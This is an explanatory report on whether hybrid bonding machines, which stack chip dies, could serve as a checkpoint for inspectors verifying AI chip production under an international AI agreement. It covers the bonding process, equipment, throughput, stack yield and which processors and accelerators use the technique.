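# Hybrid bonding machines as a checkpoint for verifying AI chip production

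## Why would an AI agreement track the machines that stack chips?

Hybrid bonding joins two pieces of silicon face to face, connecting their copper pads directly, without solder. Chipmakers already use it in volume for some stacked processors, and the makers of the memory that sits beside AI processors expect to adopt it, though the expected date keeps slipping. The machines that do the joining, called hybrid bonders, may matter to an international agreement on AI because a state making AI chips in secret would still have to assemble them, and assembly takes specialised equipment. If few firms build that equipment and every AI chip requires it, inspectors could find the factories by tracking the machines. Whether hybrid bonders meet those conditions, now or some years from now, is unsettled.

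### What goes into an AI accelerator

AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models, look like single chips from the outside, but each package contains many. A fabrication plant prints circuits onto silicon wafers, then cuts each wafer into individual chips, called dies. A large logic die does the arithmetic, though some designs instead use several smaller dies, called chiplets, that work together as one processor.

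AI chips need data quickly to make use of their fast arithmetic, so stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to the logic. Each stack consists of memory dies on top of a base die, with vertical connections through the silicon. A stack with sixteen memory dies is called "16-high". The logic and memory are usually mounted on an interposer, a slice of silicon whose fine wiring carries signals between them. *Advanced Packaging*, an online guide to AI hardware, describes Nvidia's H200 and B200 as built this way, with tens of thousands of tiny solder joints. TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures most advanced logic, sells its version of this assembly as CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

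AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*, an article on gaps in US export controls, puts memory at half the production cost of an AI chip. The memory maker bonds memory dies into stacks, and a packaging plant later joins the finished stacks to the processor. Making an accelerator therefore requires bonding machines in at least two stages, and anyone who proposes to monitor the machines has to specify which stage they mean.

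Most HBM stacks made today use microbumps, tiny solder joints that each connect a pad on one die to a pad on the next. A thermocompression (TC) bonder makes these joints by pressing the dies together and heating them until the solder melts. SK hynix, the South Korean memory maker, uses a variant called mass reflow moulded underfill (MR-MUF), which stacks all the dies, melts the solder throughout the stack in one step and then fills the gaps with moulding compound. Hybrid bonding uses no solder and joins two polished surfaces directly, insulator to insulator and copper to copper. Connections can then be closer together and the stack is shorter, but the process requires much flatter and cleaner surfaces and a different machine.

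### The problem inspectors face

An agreement that limits AI computing has to account for the chips that do it. The most detailed draft so far comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and moving every group of chips with more computing power than sixteen H100s into monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia accelerator often used as a unit for comparing computing power, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. This threshold is low enough that a state could secretly exceed it without needing a very large building.

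It is hard to find all the AI chips that already exist. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews the public evidence for the Existential Risk Observatory. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to an owning company. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest but still leave something like a million chips unaccounted for. Satellites can reliably detect data centres above roughly 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, by their cooling equipment. But a hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside. The smallest data centre that satellites can reliably detect is more than 100 times larger than the smallest group of chips the draft agreement would regulate.

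New chips are easier to track than existing ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, compared with tens of thousands of data centres. They recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards, with searches for secret data centres as a supplement. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, also judges it considerably easier to track new production than to find chips already sold and distributed.

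This approach depends on knowing which factories exist. Undeclared production, meaning chips or memory made outside the facilities that a state has reported under an agreement, would supply hidden data centres with unregistered hardware. To rule it out, inspectors look for chokepoints, which are production steps that depend on so few suppliers or machines that watching them reveals most of the production. A good chokepoint reduces the verification burden, which is the number of sites, machines and records that inspectors must check to reach a given level of confidence.

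The standard example of a chokepoint is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest circuit patterns on advanced logic. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes it. It is a very good chokepoint, but counting EUV machines misses a state that prints its logic with older lithography or diverts finished dies from a declared plant. That state still has to obtain high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and assemble the package, which is the main reason to look at the later steps.

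### What the proposals say about memory and packaging

Article VI of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues covers this most fully. A technical body set up under the agreement would track each new AI chip from fabrication until its installation in a declared facility. It would monitor steps including HBM and logic chip fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly. Where tracking is not feasible, AI chip production would stop until it is. The commentary on the article says it would be "a good start" to monitor HBM production, logic fabrication and the steps that follow, along with key inputs such as EUV machines. HBM would also help inspectors identify AI chips, since a large amount of it in a package is one of the features that distinguish an AI chip from, say, a smartphone chip.

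The same commentary acknowledges that chips are hard to inspect. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could monitor the gates of former missile factories, weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile and in some cases X-ray it. A chip's function, by contrast, is hard to determine from the outside. Scher and colleagues leave the monitoring methods and the definitions of AI chip, production facility and relevant hardware to an annex that would still have to be written.

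Packaging and memory should be good places to monitor AI chip production, mainly because so few firms do either. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging used in frontier accelerators, with no current alternative at comparable scale or yield, and that only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron produce HBM. They infer that monitoring is feasible and that governments could halt production at the few sites involved if monitoring failed.

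That inference is sound as long as the count stays low. Barnett warns that a more diffuse supply chain would make new production substantially harder to track, and Scher and colleagues mention China's emerging domestic supply chain, which already produces some notable AI chips, as a caveat to their optimism. The caveat deserves more weight than they give it, because a state with its own logic plants, memory makers and packaging houses could run an undeclared production line, and global market share is a poor guide to what that state can do at home.

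### What they say about equipment

An AI agreement would track machines as well as chips because an AI chip is useful for a few years, while a production line can keep making chips for many. Scher and colleagues therefore treat the two differently. Sales of AI chips between parties to the agreement would have a presumption of approval. Sales of the equipment that makes them would need a consensus of the Executive Council, which at first means the United States and China, and outsiders could expect a refusal. Equipment for making other advanced chips could move freely between parties. A bonder that can stack dies for both AI chips and other products could fall under either rule, and its classification would decide whether its sale needs approval.

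The closest precedent for an inventory of machines is a proposal in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Baker (2023) imagined an agreement under which states would report their most advanced AI chips to an international body, saying where each one is, what it can do and how to identify it. The same duty would cover "the machines that make them", though Baker left open which machines those would be.

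Scher and Thiergart partly answer this question. The measures they list include a registry of key production facilities (based on an assessment of current bottlenecks), chain-of-custody records for components, and tracking of major inputs such as raw materials, EUV machines and clean-room parts. They think that inspectors could be working in fabrication plants within a year, and that tracking the inputs would take one to three years and require some new technology. They made these estimates quickly, say they have low confidence in them, and assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

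*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods, including inspecting semiconductor plants and analysing customs data for unexplained movements of hardware, equipment or raw materials. Customs analysis is cheaper and needs no permission from the suspected state, but Wasil and colleagues note that a state could evade it by manufacturing locally. Although they are discussing chips, the same applies to bonding machines, since one that never crosses a border leaves no customs record.

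Proposals for international AI agreements pay less attention to chip-making equipment than to chips. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals and found some form of chip production tracking in six, inspections of fabrication plants in three and export controls on fabrication equipment in only two. They would like equipment to get more attention. They argue that a covert plant cannot currently make frontier AI chips because it would have to be too large and complex. As the computing power needed for dangerous AI falls, a smaller and simpler plant would be enough, and tracking chip-making equipment alongside chips would then strengthen the controls on fabrication.

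They do not treat equipment tracking as urgent. They think a hidden data centre becomes too small to find long before a hidden factory does, and that an inventory of tools would not reveal chips a state hid before the agreement began. They see equipment tracking as a later reinforcement, which may suit hybrid bonding, since its largest expected use is also in the future.

Governments have started to treat packaging tools as strategic goods for their own reasons. In December 2024, the United States restricted sales of HBM to China. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, the same controls extended country-wide restrictions to more equipment for HBM, ordinary memory and advanced packaging. But export controls govern sales and don't require anyone to report where machines already delivered are or what they make.

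Stockpiles also weaken any plan to watch memory stacking. AI Frontiers reports that in the month before those controls took effect, Huawei and other Chinese companies stockpiled 7 million Samsung HBM chips, probably worth more than $1 billion. Anyone with such a reserve can run a packaging line without stacking any memory, so inspectors who watched only the machines in memory plants would see nothing unusual until the reserve ran out.

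The argument that the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor starts from basic facts about ASML, TSMC and the three memory makers that are not in serious dispute. The conclusion that monitoring is feasible has less support than one would expect from the number of papers, because some of them share an institution or an author. Barnett, Scher and Thiergart, and the team behind the draft agreement all published from MIRI, and Barnett co-wrote both the draft and the paper by Wasil and colleagues. Koopmanschap and Barten, who are not from MIRI, mostly assume that chip tracking, transfer controls and plant controls are together technically sufficient, and they set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems.

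A search of this literature found no proposal that names hybrid bonders. EUV machines are the recurring example, and "packaging" usually appears as a single word in a list of steps. The case for or against watching hybrid bonders therefore has to rest on facts about the industry: who sells the machines, how many are in use, what buyers make with them and how much one machine can produce in a year.

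### Two tests for a machine worth tracking

The first test is whether the machines are scarce and distinctive. They are scarce if a few suppliers make nearly all of them and few enough exist to list. They are distinctive if an inspector can recognise one and its presence points to AI chips rather than to the many other products of semiconductor plants. Much equipment fails this test. Every AI chip has to be cut from its wafer with a dicing saw, for example, but packaging plants all over the world use these saws, so inspectors would learn almost nothing from a list of them.

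The second test is whether a state can make AI chips without the machine. Those chips only need to be good enough for the purpose, and may be slower, hotter and more expensive than anything on the open market. A government prepared to break a treaty will probably accept poor yields and a large electricity bill. Even if hybrid bonders were as rare and recognisable as EUV machines, they would be of little use as a checkpoint if a state could stack adequate chips with microbumps instead.

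## How does hybrid bonding work, and what machines does it need?

Any advanced chip plant already has most of the machines that a hybrid bonding line needs. The exceptions are the bonder and some of the instruments that check the bonds, so an inventory for an AI agreement would concentrate on those. The other steps in the process still matter to inspectors because they determine where a state could put a line and how many of the line's chip stacks would work.

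### From copper pads to a finished bond

Early attempts to join wafers without solder pressed copper directly against copper. According to *Hybrid & Fusion Bonding*, by Pleschke and Dragoi (2026) of EV Group, an Austrian maker of wafer bonders, this failed because the copper pads covered less than 10–15% of the wafer. Most of the surface was unattached, and many wafers broke when the plant later ground them thinner. Hybrid bonding also joins the insulator between the pads, which gives the bond its strength.

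The process starts with a wafer whose circuits are complete. According to *Hybrid Bonding Process Flow*, a guide from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Xie and Koch, 2024), the plant coats the wafer with an insulating film, usually silicon carbon nitride, then etches tiny holes in the film and fills them with copper to form pads. A die in the middle of a stack also needs through-silicon vias, copper-filled shafts that carry power and signals from one face to the other. Stacks with microbumps need these vias too, so inspectors could not tell which kind of bonding a plant uses from finding the equipment that makes them.

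Before polishing, the plant heats the insulating film to drive out trapped gas. Otherwise the gas would escape after bonding and leave bubbles between the surfaces.

A polisher then works the wafer with a chemical slurry until the insulator is almost perfectly flat. Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026) puts the permitted variation at about 0.2 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom. Pleschke and Dragoi give a looser limit of 0.5 nanometres for average roughness. The copper has to end up 3 to 5 nanometres below the insulator, because it expands more than the insulator when the furnace heats it. As a rule of thumb, every 50°C of heating raises the copper by 1 nanometre per micron of thickness, so a pad 1 micron thick that starts 5 nanometres low would reach the surface after about 250°C of heating. The pads may never meet if the polisher removes too much copper,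 while any excess left behind can hold the insulators apart before they stick together.

A plant that will stack single dies tests the wafer and cuts it up at this point, and both steps can damage the surface. Test needles scratch the pads, so the plant may have to polish again. Patel and colleagues report that plants generally cut with lasers or plasma because blade saws throw off particles. However, engineers writing in Chip Scale Review (2023) got equivalent results from a mechanical saw, a laser method and plasma, so a line may not need special cutting equipment.

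A nitrogen plasma then activates the surfaces, which makes them attract water, and a final rinse removes particles. According to Pleschke and Dragoi, activation also lowers the temperature that the bond needs later from above 1,000°C, which would destroy finished circuits, to about 400°C.

The bonder lines up the two sets of pads and brings the surfaces together at room temperature. The insulators stick weakly on contact. To join whole wafers, the bonder presses with a pin at one point, usually the centre, and contact spreads outwards in a wave that pushes out the air.

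A furnace then heats the joined pieces. The copper expands until facing pads meet and fuse, and the bond between the insulators reaches its full strength. Tom's Hardware gives a temperature of 200–300°C, while Pleschke and Dragoi describe one to two hours at 300–400°C.

The French research institute CEA-Leti reached yields above 97% after heating to only 100°C and without plasma activation, according to *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026). The article reviews results from the 2026 Electronic Components and Technology Conference (ECTC), a major chip-packaging meeting. If the method reaches production, a hybrid bonding line could operate without a plasma unit.

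Finally, the plant checks for misaligned pads and for voids, which are gaps where the surfaces failed to join. In a conference talk, *The Quest for 3D Hybrid Bonding*, Vardaman (2025) argued that plants need to measure the alignment of every die and that existing methods were too slow. EV Group (2025) had already introduced an instrument that measures every die on a wafer, and says it is up to 15 times as fast as its earlier one.

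Microbump bonding tolerates much more misalignment and warping than hybrid bonding. Vardaman presented figures from KLA, a maker of inspection equipment, in which a microbump can land 3 to 10 microns off target, while a hybrid bond has to be within 0.3 microns. Dies can be warped by 60 to 100 microns for microbump bonding, but by only 10 to 20 microns for hybrid bonding.

### Why one particle ruins many connections

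Microbumps leave a gap between the dies, which the plant fills with resin or film, and a small particle can sit in the gap without doing harm. Hybrid bonding leaves no gap, so a particle lifts the upper piece. Because silicon is too stiff to bend sharply around the particle, the piece stays lifted over a wide area, where nothing connects. According to Patel and colleagues, a particle 1 micron high produces a void 10 millimetres across, 10,000 times the particle's height.

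The number of lost connections depends on the pitch, which is the distance between the centres of neighbouring pads. If the pads form a square grid with a pitch of 9 microns, a void 10 millimetres across covers nearly a million of them. At 6 microns, the tightest pitch TSMC now offers, the same void covers more than two million.

Particles come from cutting, grinding and polishing, and from friction in the bonder's moving parts. Patel and colleagues therefore say hybrid bonding needs at least an ISO 3 cleanroom, one of the cleanest classes, and report that TSMC and Intel aim for the stricter ISO 2 or ISO 1. Chip plants already work in such conditions, but most packaging companies would have to build new cleanrooms.

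A softer insulator might relax this requirement. Ahmad and colleagues describe bonds that use polymers, which give way slightly around particles and rough spots. Mitsui Chemicals and the packaging company ASE demonstrated a polymer bond at 200°C with a pitch of 10 microns. But Pleschke and Dragoi recall that chip plants rejected an earlier polymer method because it added steps and could contaminate the production line. A 10-micron pitch is also only a small improvement over microbumps, which Tom's Hardware reports are approaching that pitch in the latest memory.

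### Joining whole wafers or single dies

Hybrid bonding has two main forms. Wafer-to-wafer (W2W) bonding joins two whole wafers in one step, before the bonded pair is cut into dies. Die-to-wafer (D2W) bonding places single dies one after another onto a wafer.

W2W achieves a finer pitch than D2W. At ECTC in May 2026, the Belgian research centre imec (2026) and EV Group presented W2W bonds at a pitch of 200 nanometres, with every die on a 300-millimetre wafer aligned to within 40 nanometres. At the same conference, CEA-Leti (2026) presented D2W bonds at a pitch of 1 micron. At one-fifth of that pitch, the W2W bonds fit 25 times as many connections into the same area.

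Both are research results. imec used test wafers with four layers of wiring rather than a product, and production pitches are still several microns. A state that would accept slower chips does not need a pitch of 200 nanometres, so these records are little evidence of what a hidden production line would require.

W2W is also faster, because the machine aligns all the dies at once, while a D2W bonder has to pick up, align and place each die separately. Patel and colleagues put the initial W2W bond at about 20 minutes per pair of wafers in 2024, however many dies the wafers held. EV Group's brochure *GEMINI FB BONDSCALE* gives a much higher rate for the BONDSCALE, up to 40 wafers an hour, but that machine joins plain insulating layers and does not have to line up copper pads.

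The main disadvantage of W2W is that it joins defective dies to good ones. If 90% of the dies on each wafer work, only 81% of the pairs will have two working dies, even with perfect bonding. D2W avoids this because the plant tests the dies first and bonds only those that pass. W2W also requires dies of the same size on both wafers, whereas D2W can put a small die on a large one or combine dies from different production processes. Patel and colleagues conclude that W2W is cheaper for small dies, most of which work, and that D2W is cheaper for large ones.

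The dies in an HBM stack could all be the same size, so W2W would be possible in principle. According to Vardaman, Micron prefers D2W for HBM because the losses from W2W accumulate with every layer.

Some plants combine the two methods in collective D2W bonding. A machine first attaches tested dies to a temporary carrier wafer, and a W2W bonder then joins them to the target wafer in one step. The plant can clean the dies together just before the final bond, but errors in placing the dies add to errors in aligning the wafers. Patel and colleagues describe TSMC using this approach for AMD processors with stacked cache memory. Each processor took four die placements and one wafer bond.

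An inventory that listed only D2W bonders could therefore miss part of a line that stacks single dies. It would also have to cover W2W bonders, and perhaps the machines that place dies on carriers.

### The machines of a full line

A D2W line needs roughly the following equipment.

| Step | Machines | Specific to hybrid bonding? |
|---|---|---|
| Form the pads | Film deposition, lithography, etching and copper-plating tools | No, standard in chip plants |
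| Polish | Chemical-mechanical polisher | No, standard in chip plants |
| Test and cut | Electrical tester; saw, laser or plasma cutter | No |
| Clean and activate | Wet cleaner and plasma chamber | No, though some bonders have them built in |
| Align and join | Hybrid bonder | Yes |
| Heat | Furnace | No, standard in chip plants |
| Inspect | Infrared or acoustic microscope; alignment metrology | Partly, since some alignment tools measure only D2W bonds |

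None of the general equipment has to be the most advanced of its kind. The KLA figures list a 248-nanometre scanner, a type of lithography machine much older than EUV, for printing the pads. A state without EUV machines could therefore still print them.

Deposition, etching, plating and polishing tools would look normal in a chip plant but would be more conspicuous in a packaging plant. Patel and colleagues note that packaging companies such as ASE and Amkor have relatively little experience with these processes. An inspector who found all of these tools in a packaging plant would have reason to ask what they were for. Hiding a hybrid bonding line inside an existing chip plant would therefore require few unusual purchases beyond the bonders and their metrology tools.

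Some of the ordinary equipment can be built into the bonder. EV Group's GEMINI FB, a wafer-to-wafer hybrid bonder, holds up to six process modules in addition to its aligner, including modules for cleaning and plasma activation. It can also have a module that separates badly aligned wafers so that the plant can bond them again.

### Kinex, an integrated D2W system

Kinex puts several of these machines into one enclosure. Applied Materials (2025), an American equipment maker, developed it with the Dutch bonder maker Besi and calls it the first integrated D2W hybrid bonder. At least one other machine, SUSS's *XBC300 Gen2 D2W Wafer Bonder*, also combines surface activation and die placement.

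Inside a Kinex, the parts go through wet cleaning, plasma activation and a chamber that removes absorbed gas. A Besi bonder then joins them with an accuracy of about 100 nanometres, and an infrared instrument measures the alignment. Applied Materials' *Hybrid Bonding at Scale* (2025), a brief by the analyst firm Futurum, explains that combining these steps in one machine helps mainly by controlling how long parts wait between them. An activated surface gradually loses its reactivity, and a long or variable wait leads to more voids.

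Built-in measurement also allows quicker corrections. According to the brief, an alignment check takes about 10 minutes in a Kinex, down from one to two hours. Applied distributes the brief, so these figures are best read as a supplier's claims.

Kinex systems can contain different numbers of bonders. Laboratories would use one or two, early production lines two to four, and high-volume lines up to six. An inventory that counted Kinex systems without recording the number of bonders in each could therefore be wrong about bonding capacity by a factor of six.

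A plant that uses Kinex still needs other machines to form and polish the pads, and a separate furnace to heat the bonded parts. Applied Materials' product page, *Kinex Integrated Die-to-Wafer Hybrid Bonding System*, lists built-in heating only as a future addition.

Raaijmakers (2025) points out in *With Kinex, Applied and Besi provide a glimpse into their hybrid bonding* that Kinex seals the hybrid bonding process off from the surrounding room, so packaging plants that aren't as clean as a chip plant could eventually use it. A fab-grade cleanroom would then be a less reliable sign of hybrid bonding, because a state could polish its wafers in a declared chip plant and bond them in a building without such a cleanroom.

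### How fast D2W bonders run

Manufacturers' ratings suggest that D2W bonding is fairly quick. Besi's Datacon 8800 CHAMEO ultra plus AC, a bonder that can work alone or as part of a larger system, is rated at up to 2,000 placements an hour. Tom's Hardware, citing the two manufacturers, reports about 1,600 for Kinex.

Reported throughput in actual use is lower. In an October 2026 SemiAnalysis article, *ASML Is Building a Hybrid Bonding Tool!*, Zhang, Wong and colleagues put the upper limit in current applications at one wafer an hour, based on their own check. In December 2025, Raaijmakers also described throughput as "still poor".

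The size of the gap depends on how many placements each wafer needs, which varies by product. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 640 sites of 100 square millimetres each. With one die per site, one wafer an hour means 640 placements an hour, about a third of Besi's rating. With three dies per site, it means 1,920, almost the full rating. But a wafer holds only about 65 sites of 800 square millimetres, which is close to the largest size for a processor die. At that size, one wafer an hour with one die per site would be 3% of the rating.

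A real gap could have several causes. Besi's figure is for a "dry cycle", which presumably means that the machine goes through its motions without bonding any product. In production, the machine also has to align the pads precisely, let the surfaces make contact and check the result. At 2,000 dies an hour, it would have 1.8 seconds for each die.

Chip Scale Review gives about 2,000 units an hour for older placement machines accurate only to within 3 to 5 microns. Besi specifies the same speed with an accuracy of 100 nanometres, which is 30 to 50 times finer. A plant losing too many dies to misalignment might well run the machine more slowly, since greater precision usually takes more time.

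Bonders also sit idle while the plant changes wafers, switches tools for a different type of die, cleans the machine or investigates a drift in alignment, and while they wait for freshly activated parts. ASML's patents describe a bonder in which dies travel around a track on separate holders. Zhang and colleagues expect this design to keep each station busier, which suggests that idle time limits existing machines.

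It is unclear how much each of these factors contributes. Estimates of what a hidden line could produce should start from the observed number of wafers an hour and the number of dies on each wafer. Using the rated speed would probably overstate the line's output and so understate the number of bonders it needs.

### How many tall stacks survive

Output also depends on yield, which matters more as stacks get taller. A 16-high HBM stack needs sixteen successful bonds, including the one to the base die. Suppose that each bond succeeds with probability *y*, that failures are independent and that one failure ruins the stack. The probability that the whole stack works is then

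*Y* = *y*¹⁶

If each bond succeeds 99% of the time (*y* = 0.99), 85% of stacks work, but at *y* = 0.95 only 44% do. For 90% of stacks to work, each bond would have to succeed about 99.3% of the time.

These figures assume that the plant tests every die before bonding. With W2W bonding, untested dies would add their own failures. If 95% of the dies were good and 99% of the bonds succeeded, only 36% of stacks would have seventeen good dies and sixteen good bonds. Micron prefers D2W because of this accumulated loss.

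The formula may also overestimate yield, because bonds in a tall stack are not independent. Vardaman reports that some companies have found voids in the bottom few dies that were not there when the machine placed those dies. Each added die adds warpage, and the accumulated stress may pull earlier bonds apart. A yield measured on a short stack could therefore overstate how many tall stacks would work.

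A commercial memory maker could not tolerate losing more than half its stacks, but a government breaking a treaty might. If the government discovered failures only at the end, it would use about 36 memory dies for every working stack at a 95% bond yield, compared with 19 at a 99% yield. It could probably accept the wasted silicon, but it would also need nearly twice as much bonder time for the same output, so it would have to acquire and hide more machines.

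## Which chips are hybrid-bonded today?

Hybrid bonders are also used to make chips other than AI accelerators, which limits what inspectors can conclude from finding one. Zhang and colleagues report that die-to-wafer (D2W) bonding is used in volume production only for logic chips, while wafer-to-wafer (W2W) bonding is used for image sensors and 3D NAND, the flash memory in phones and solid-state drives. The logic chips include both AI accelerators and ordinary processors for desktop computers and servers, and TSMC uses the same bonding process for both.

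### Ordinary processors

AMD, an American chip designer, has sold processors with hybrid-bonded cache since 2022. Cache is fast memory that keeps data close to a processor's cores. AMD's 3D V-Cache is a separate cache die that TSMC bonds to the processor die. According to Tom's Hardware, AMD claims this bonding fits roughly 15 times as many connections into a given area as conventional packaging with microbumps.

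TSMC sells this process as SoIC (System on Integrated Chips). TSMC offered a pitch of 9 microns in 2023 and 6 microns in 2025, and plans 4.5 microns by 2029. The first generation could only bond the face of one die to the back of another, so every signal had to cross the lower die in a through-silicon via. The second generation can also bond two dies face to face, which brings their wiring layers into direct contact. Figures from the chip designer Broadcom, reported in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC SoIC 3D stacking roadmap outlines path from 6-micron pitches today*, are 1,500 signals per square millimetre for face-to-back bonding and 14,000 for face-to-face.

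Chip designers have adopted SoIC more slowly than CoWoS, TSMC's side-by-side packaging, and have been slow to use SoIC's finest pitch. Fujitsu's Monaka, a server processor that Broadcom helped design, uses a 9-micron pitch even though TSMC already offers 6. An inventory limited to the newest and most accurate bonders could therefore miss machines that are good enough to make current products.

TSMC's SoIC capacity was a few thousand wafers a month in 2024, according to analysts cited by Tom's Hardware. TrendForce's *AMD Unveils MI455X Targeting Nvidia Rubin; TSMC 2nm, CoWoS-L Demand Seen Rising* (2026) relays an estimate of 15,000–20,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and twice that a year later. This estimate is fairly weak evidence because it comes from unnamed investors via a Taiwanese newspaper. But it fits TSMC's own projection of more than 80% annual growth for CoWoS and SoIC through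 2027, reported in Public TV's *TSMC unveils advanced packaging breakthroughs and 2nm roadmap at symposium*. At that rate, 5,000 wafers a month would become about 16,000 in two years.

Intel has its own hybrid bonding process, Foveros Direct. In the first half of 2026, Intel began shipping Clearwater Forest, a server processor that uses Foveros Direct to join compute dies to base dies at a 9-micron pitch. Intel has also described a second generation of the process with a 3-micron pitch. Intel's earlier data-centre graphics processor, Ponte Vecchio, used microbumps to connect its chiplets, so Intel was building complex multi-die processors before it had hybrid bonding in volume.

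Marketing can make these products look more like AI hardware than they are. In February, under a headline about "powering AI revolution", Broadcom (2026) announced that it had started shipping the first chip on its "3.5D" platform, which combines vertical stacking with side-by-side packaging. The chip was Monaka, a general-purpose processor with 144 cores and ordinary DDR5 memory instead of HBM. Tom's Hardware later reported that Broadcom was still supplying samples and planned volume production for 2027.

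### Which AI accelerators use it

AMD has used hybrid bonding in its main AI accelerators since the MI300 series. *AMD Instinct MI300X Processor Floorplan Analysis*, from the chip teardown firm TechInsights, describes up to eight compute dies bonded on top of four input/output dies. These stacks sit on a CoWoS interposer alongside eight stacks of HBM. The conference paper *AMD Instinct™ MI300X Accelerator* shows that the HBM stacks still use microbumps. Making an MI300X therefore requires both hybrid bonders and the older kind used for microbumps.

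The MI350 series and the new MI455X keep the stacked design. In the MI455X, hybrid bonding attaches eight compute dies to two base dies, four on each, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*. TSMC then connects the base dies to each other, to two input/output dies and to twelve stacks of HBM4 using CoWoS-L, a CoWoS variant with small silicon bridges instead of one large interposer.

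ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* attributes the design to cost and yield. A defect wastes less silicon in a small die than in a large one. AMD can also make the compute dies on TSMC's newest process and the base dies on an older one, but the design adds the risk of bad bonds.

These accelerators are a substantial product line. AMD planned to begin MI455X deliveries in the second half of 2026. TrendForce reports that the AI developer Anthropic will install MI450-series accelerators, with a first phase of 1 gigawatt due in the first half of 2027. TSMC could not make AMD's accelerators as designed without hybrid bonders, so the checkpoint already exists for them, whether or not memory makers adopt hybrid bonding for HBM.

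Broadcom may soon add to the number of hybrid-bonded chips. It says it will ship custom AI accelerators based on its 3.5D platform to other customers from the second half of 2026, but does not name those customers. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom unveils gigantic 3.5D XDSiP platform for AI XPUs* confirms that the platform uses hybrid copper bonding and has room for twelve HBM stacks. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* links the platform to OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, but this is an analyst's inference and does not establish how Broadcom assembles the chip.

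Nvidia, which dominates the market, does not stack its compute dies. Its Rubin accelerator was moving into mass production by April 2026, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026), and ServeTheHome says that Rubin lacks AMD's stacked design. Tom's Hardware lists Rubin's peak speed for 16-bit matrix arithmetic as 4 petaflops (4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second), about 80% of the MI455X's 5.03. Both chips are slower than this in use, and part of AMD's lead may come from its compute dies, which TSMC makes on a newer process than Nvidia's. Rubin is still good evidence that designers can produce a leading accelerator without hybrid bonding.

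This will probably change with Feynman, the Nvidia generation planned for 2028. heise online's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM* reports that Feynman will have stacked processor dies. TweakTown, citing the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes, puts mass production in the second half of 2028 and calls Feynman the first Nvidia technology to use SoIC. If so, Rubin Ultra, which Nvidia plans for 2027, will not use it either. TSMC (2026) also plans to let customers stack dies made on its A14 process on each other in 2029, one year after A14 enters production.

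It is less clear whether Google's accelerators use hybrid bonding. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* reports large orders of CoWoS wafers for the eighth generation, but AMD's stacked accelerators also use CoWoS, so the orders do not show whether Google's chips are hybrid-bonded. ServeTheHome's diagram of the TPU 8i, one of the two eighth-generation chips, distinguishes compute dies from an input/output die but does not show how they are joined. Ahmad and colleagues expect the ninth generation to use Intel's EMIB-T, which connects neighbouring dies through small silicon bridges and solder bumps. Those side-by-side connections would not need hybrid bonding, though a designer could still use it to stack dies above the bridges.

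A search found no account of how the dies are joined in Amazon's Trainium, Microsoft's Maia or Meta's MTIA. In 2026, AMD's leading accelerators depend on hybrid bonding and Nvidia's do not. Broadcom's custom designs will likely use hybrid bonding as well.

### Optical parts

Hybrid bonding is also used in the networks that connect accelerators. TSMC's COUPE is an optical engine, a component that converts electrical signals to light and back. It has an electronic die stacked on a photonic die. According to the trade publication Converge Digest, TSMC joins the two with SoIC-X, a version of the SoIC process.

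The first COUPE products are modules that plug into network equipment. A later version will sit inside the package of a network switch, which shortens the electrical path. TSMC plans to start producing an in-package version in 2026 and claims it is twice as power-efficient as a pluggable module on the circuit board.

Many of these parts will go into AI data centres, but they do no AI computing. An inspector who traced a bonder's output to an AI company might therefore have found a supplier of network parts rather than AI chips. To tell the difference, the inspector would need records of what the machine bonded as well as who bought the result.

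### Image sensors and flash memory

The main W2W products, image sensors and 3D NAND, have little to do with AI processors. A modern image sensor can consist of a layer of light-sensitive pixels and a layer of circuits that read them. Some 3D NAND is similarly divided into memory cells and control circuits. In both cases the two dies are the same size, as W2W bonding requires.

Sony, the largest maker of image sensors, uses copper-to-copper bonding in many of them. Kioxia of Japan and YMTC of China make flash memory by bonding wafers. Both kinds of chip go into smartphones, which sell more than a billion units a year. Many phones contain sensors or flash made in other ways, so phone sales are only a rough guide to scale, but they suggest an industry much larger than the one for stacked accelerators.

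| Product | Method | AI chip? | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors with 3D V-Cache | D2W | No | AMD designs, TSMC bonds |
| Clearwater Forest | D2W | No, server processor | Intel |
| Monaka (volume production planned for 2027) | D2W | No, server processor | Fujitsu and Broadcom design, TSMC bonds |
| MI300, MI350 and MI455X | D2W | Yes | AMD designs, TSMC bonds |
| Custom accelerators on Broadcom's 3.5D platform (planned from late 2026) | D2W | Yes | Broadcom designs, TSMC bonds |
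| COUPE optical engine | D2W | No, network part | TSMC |
| Image sensors | W2W | No | Sony and others |
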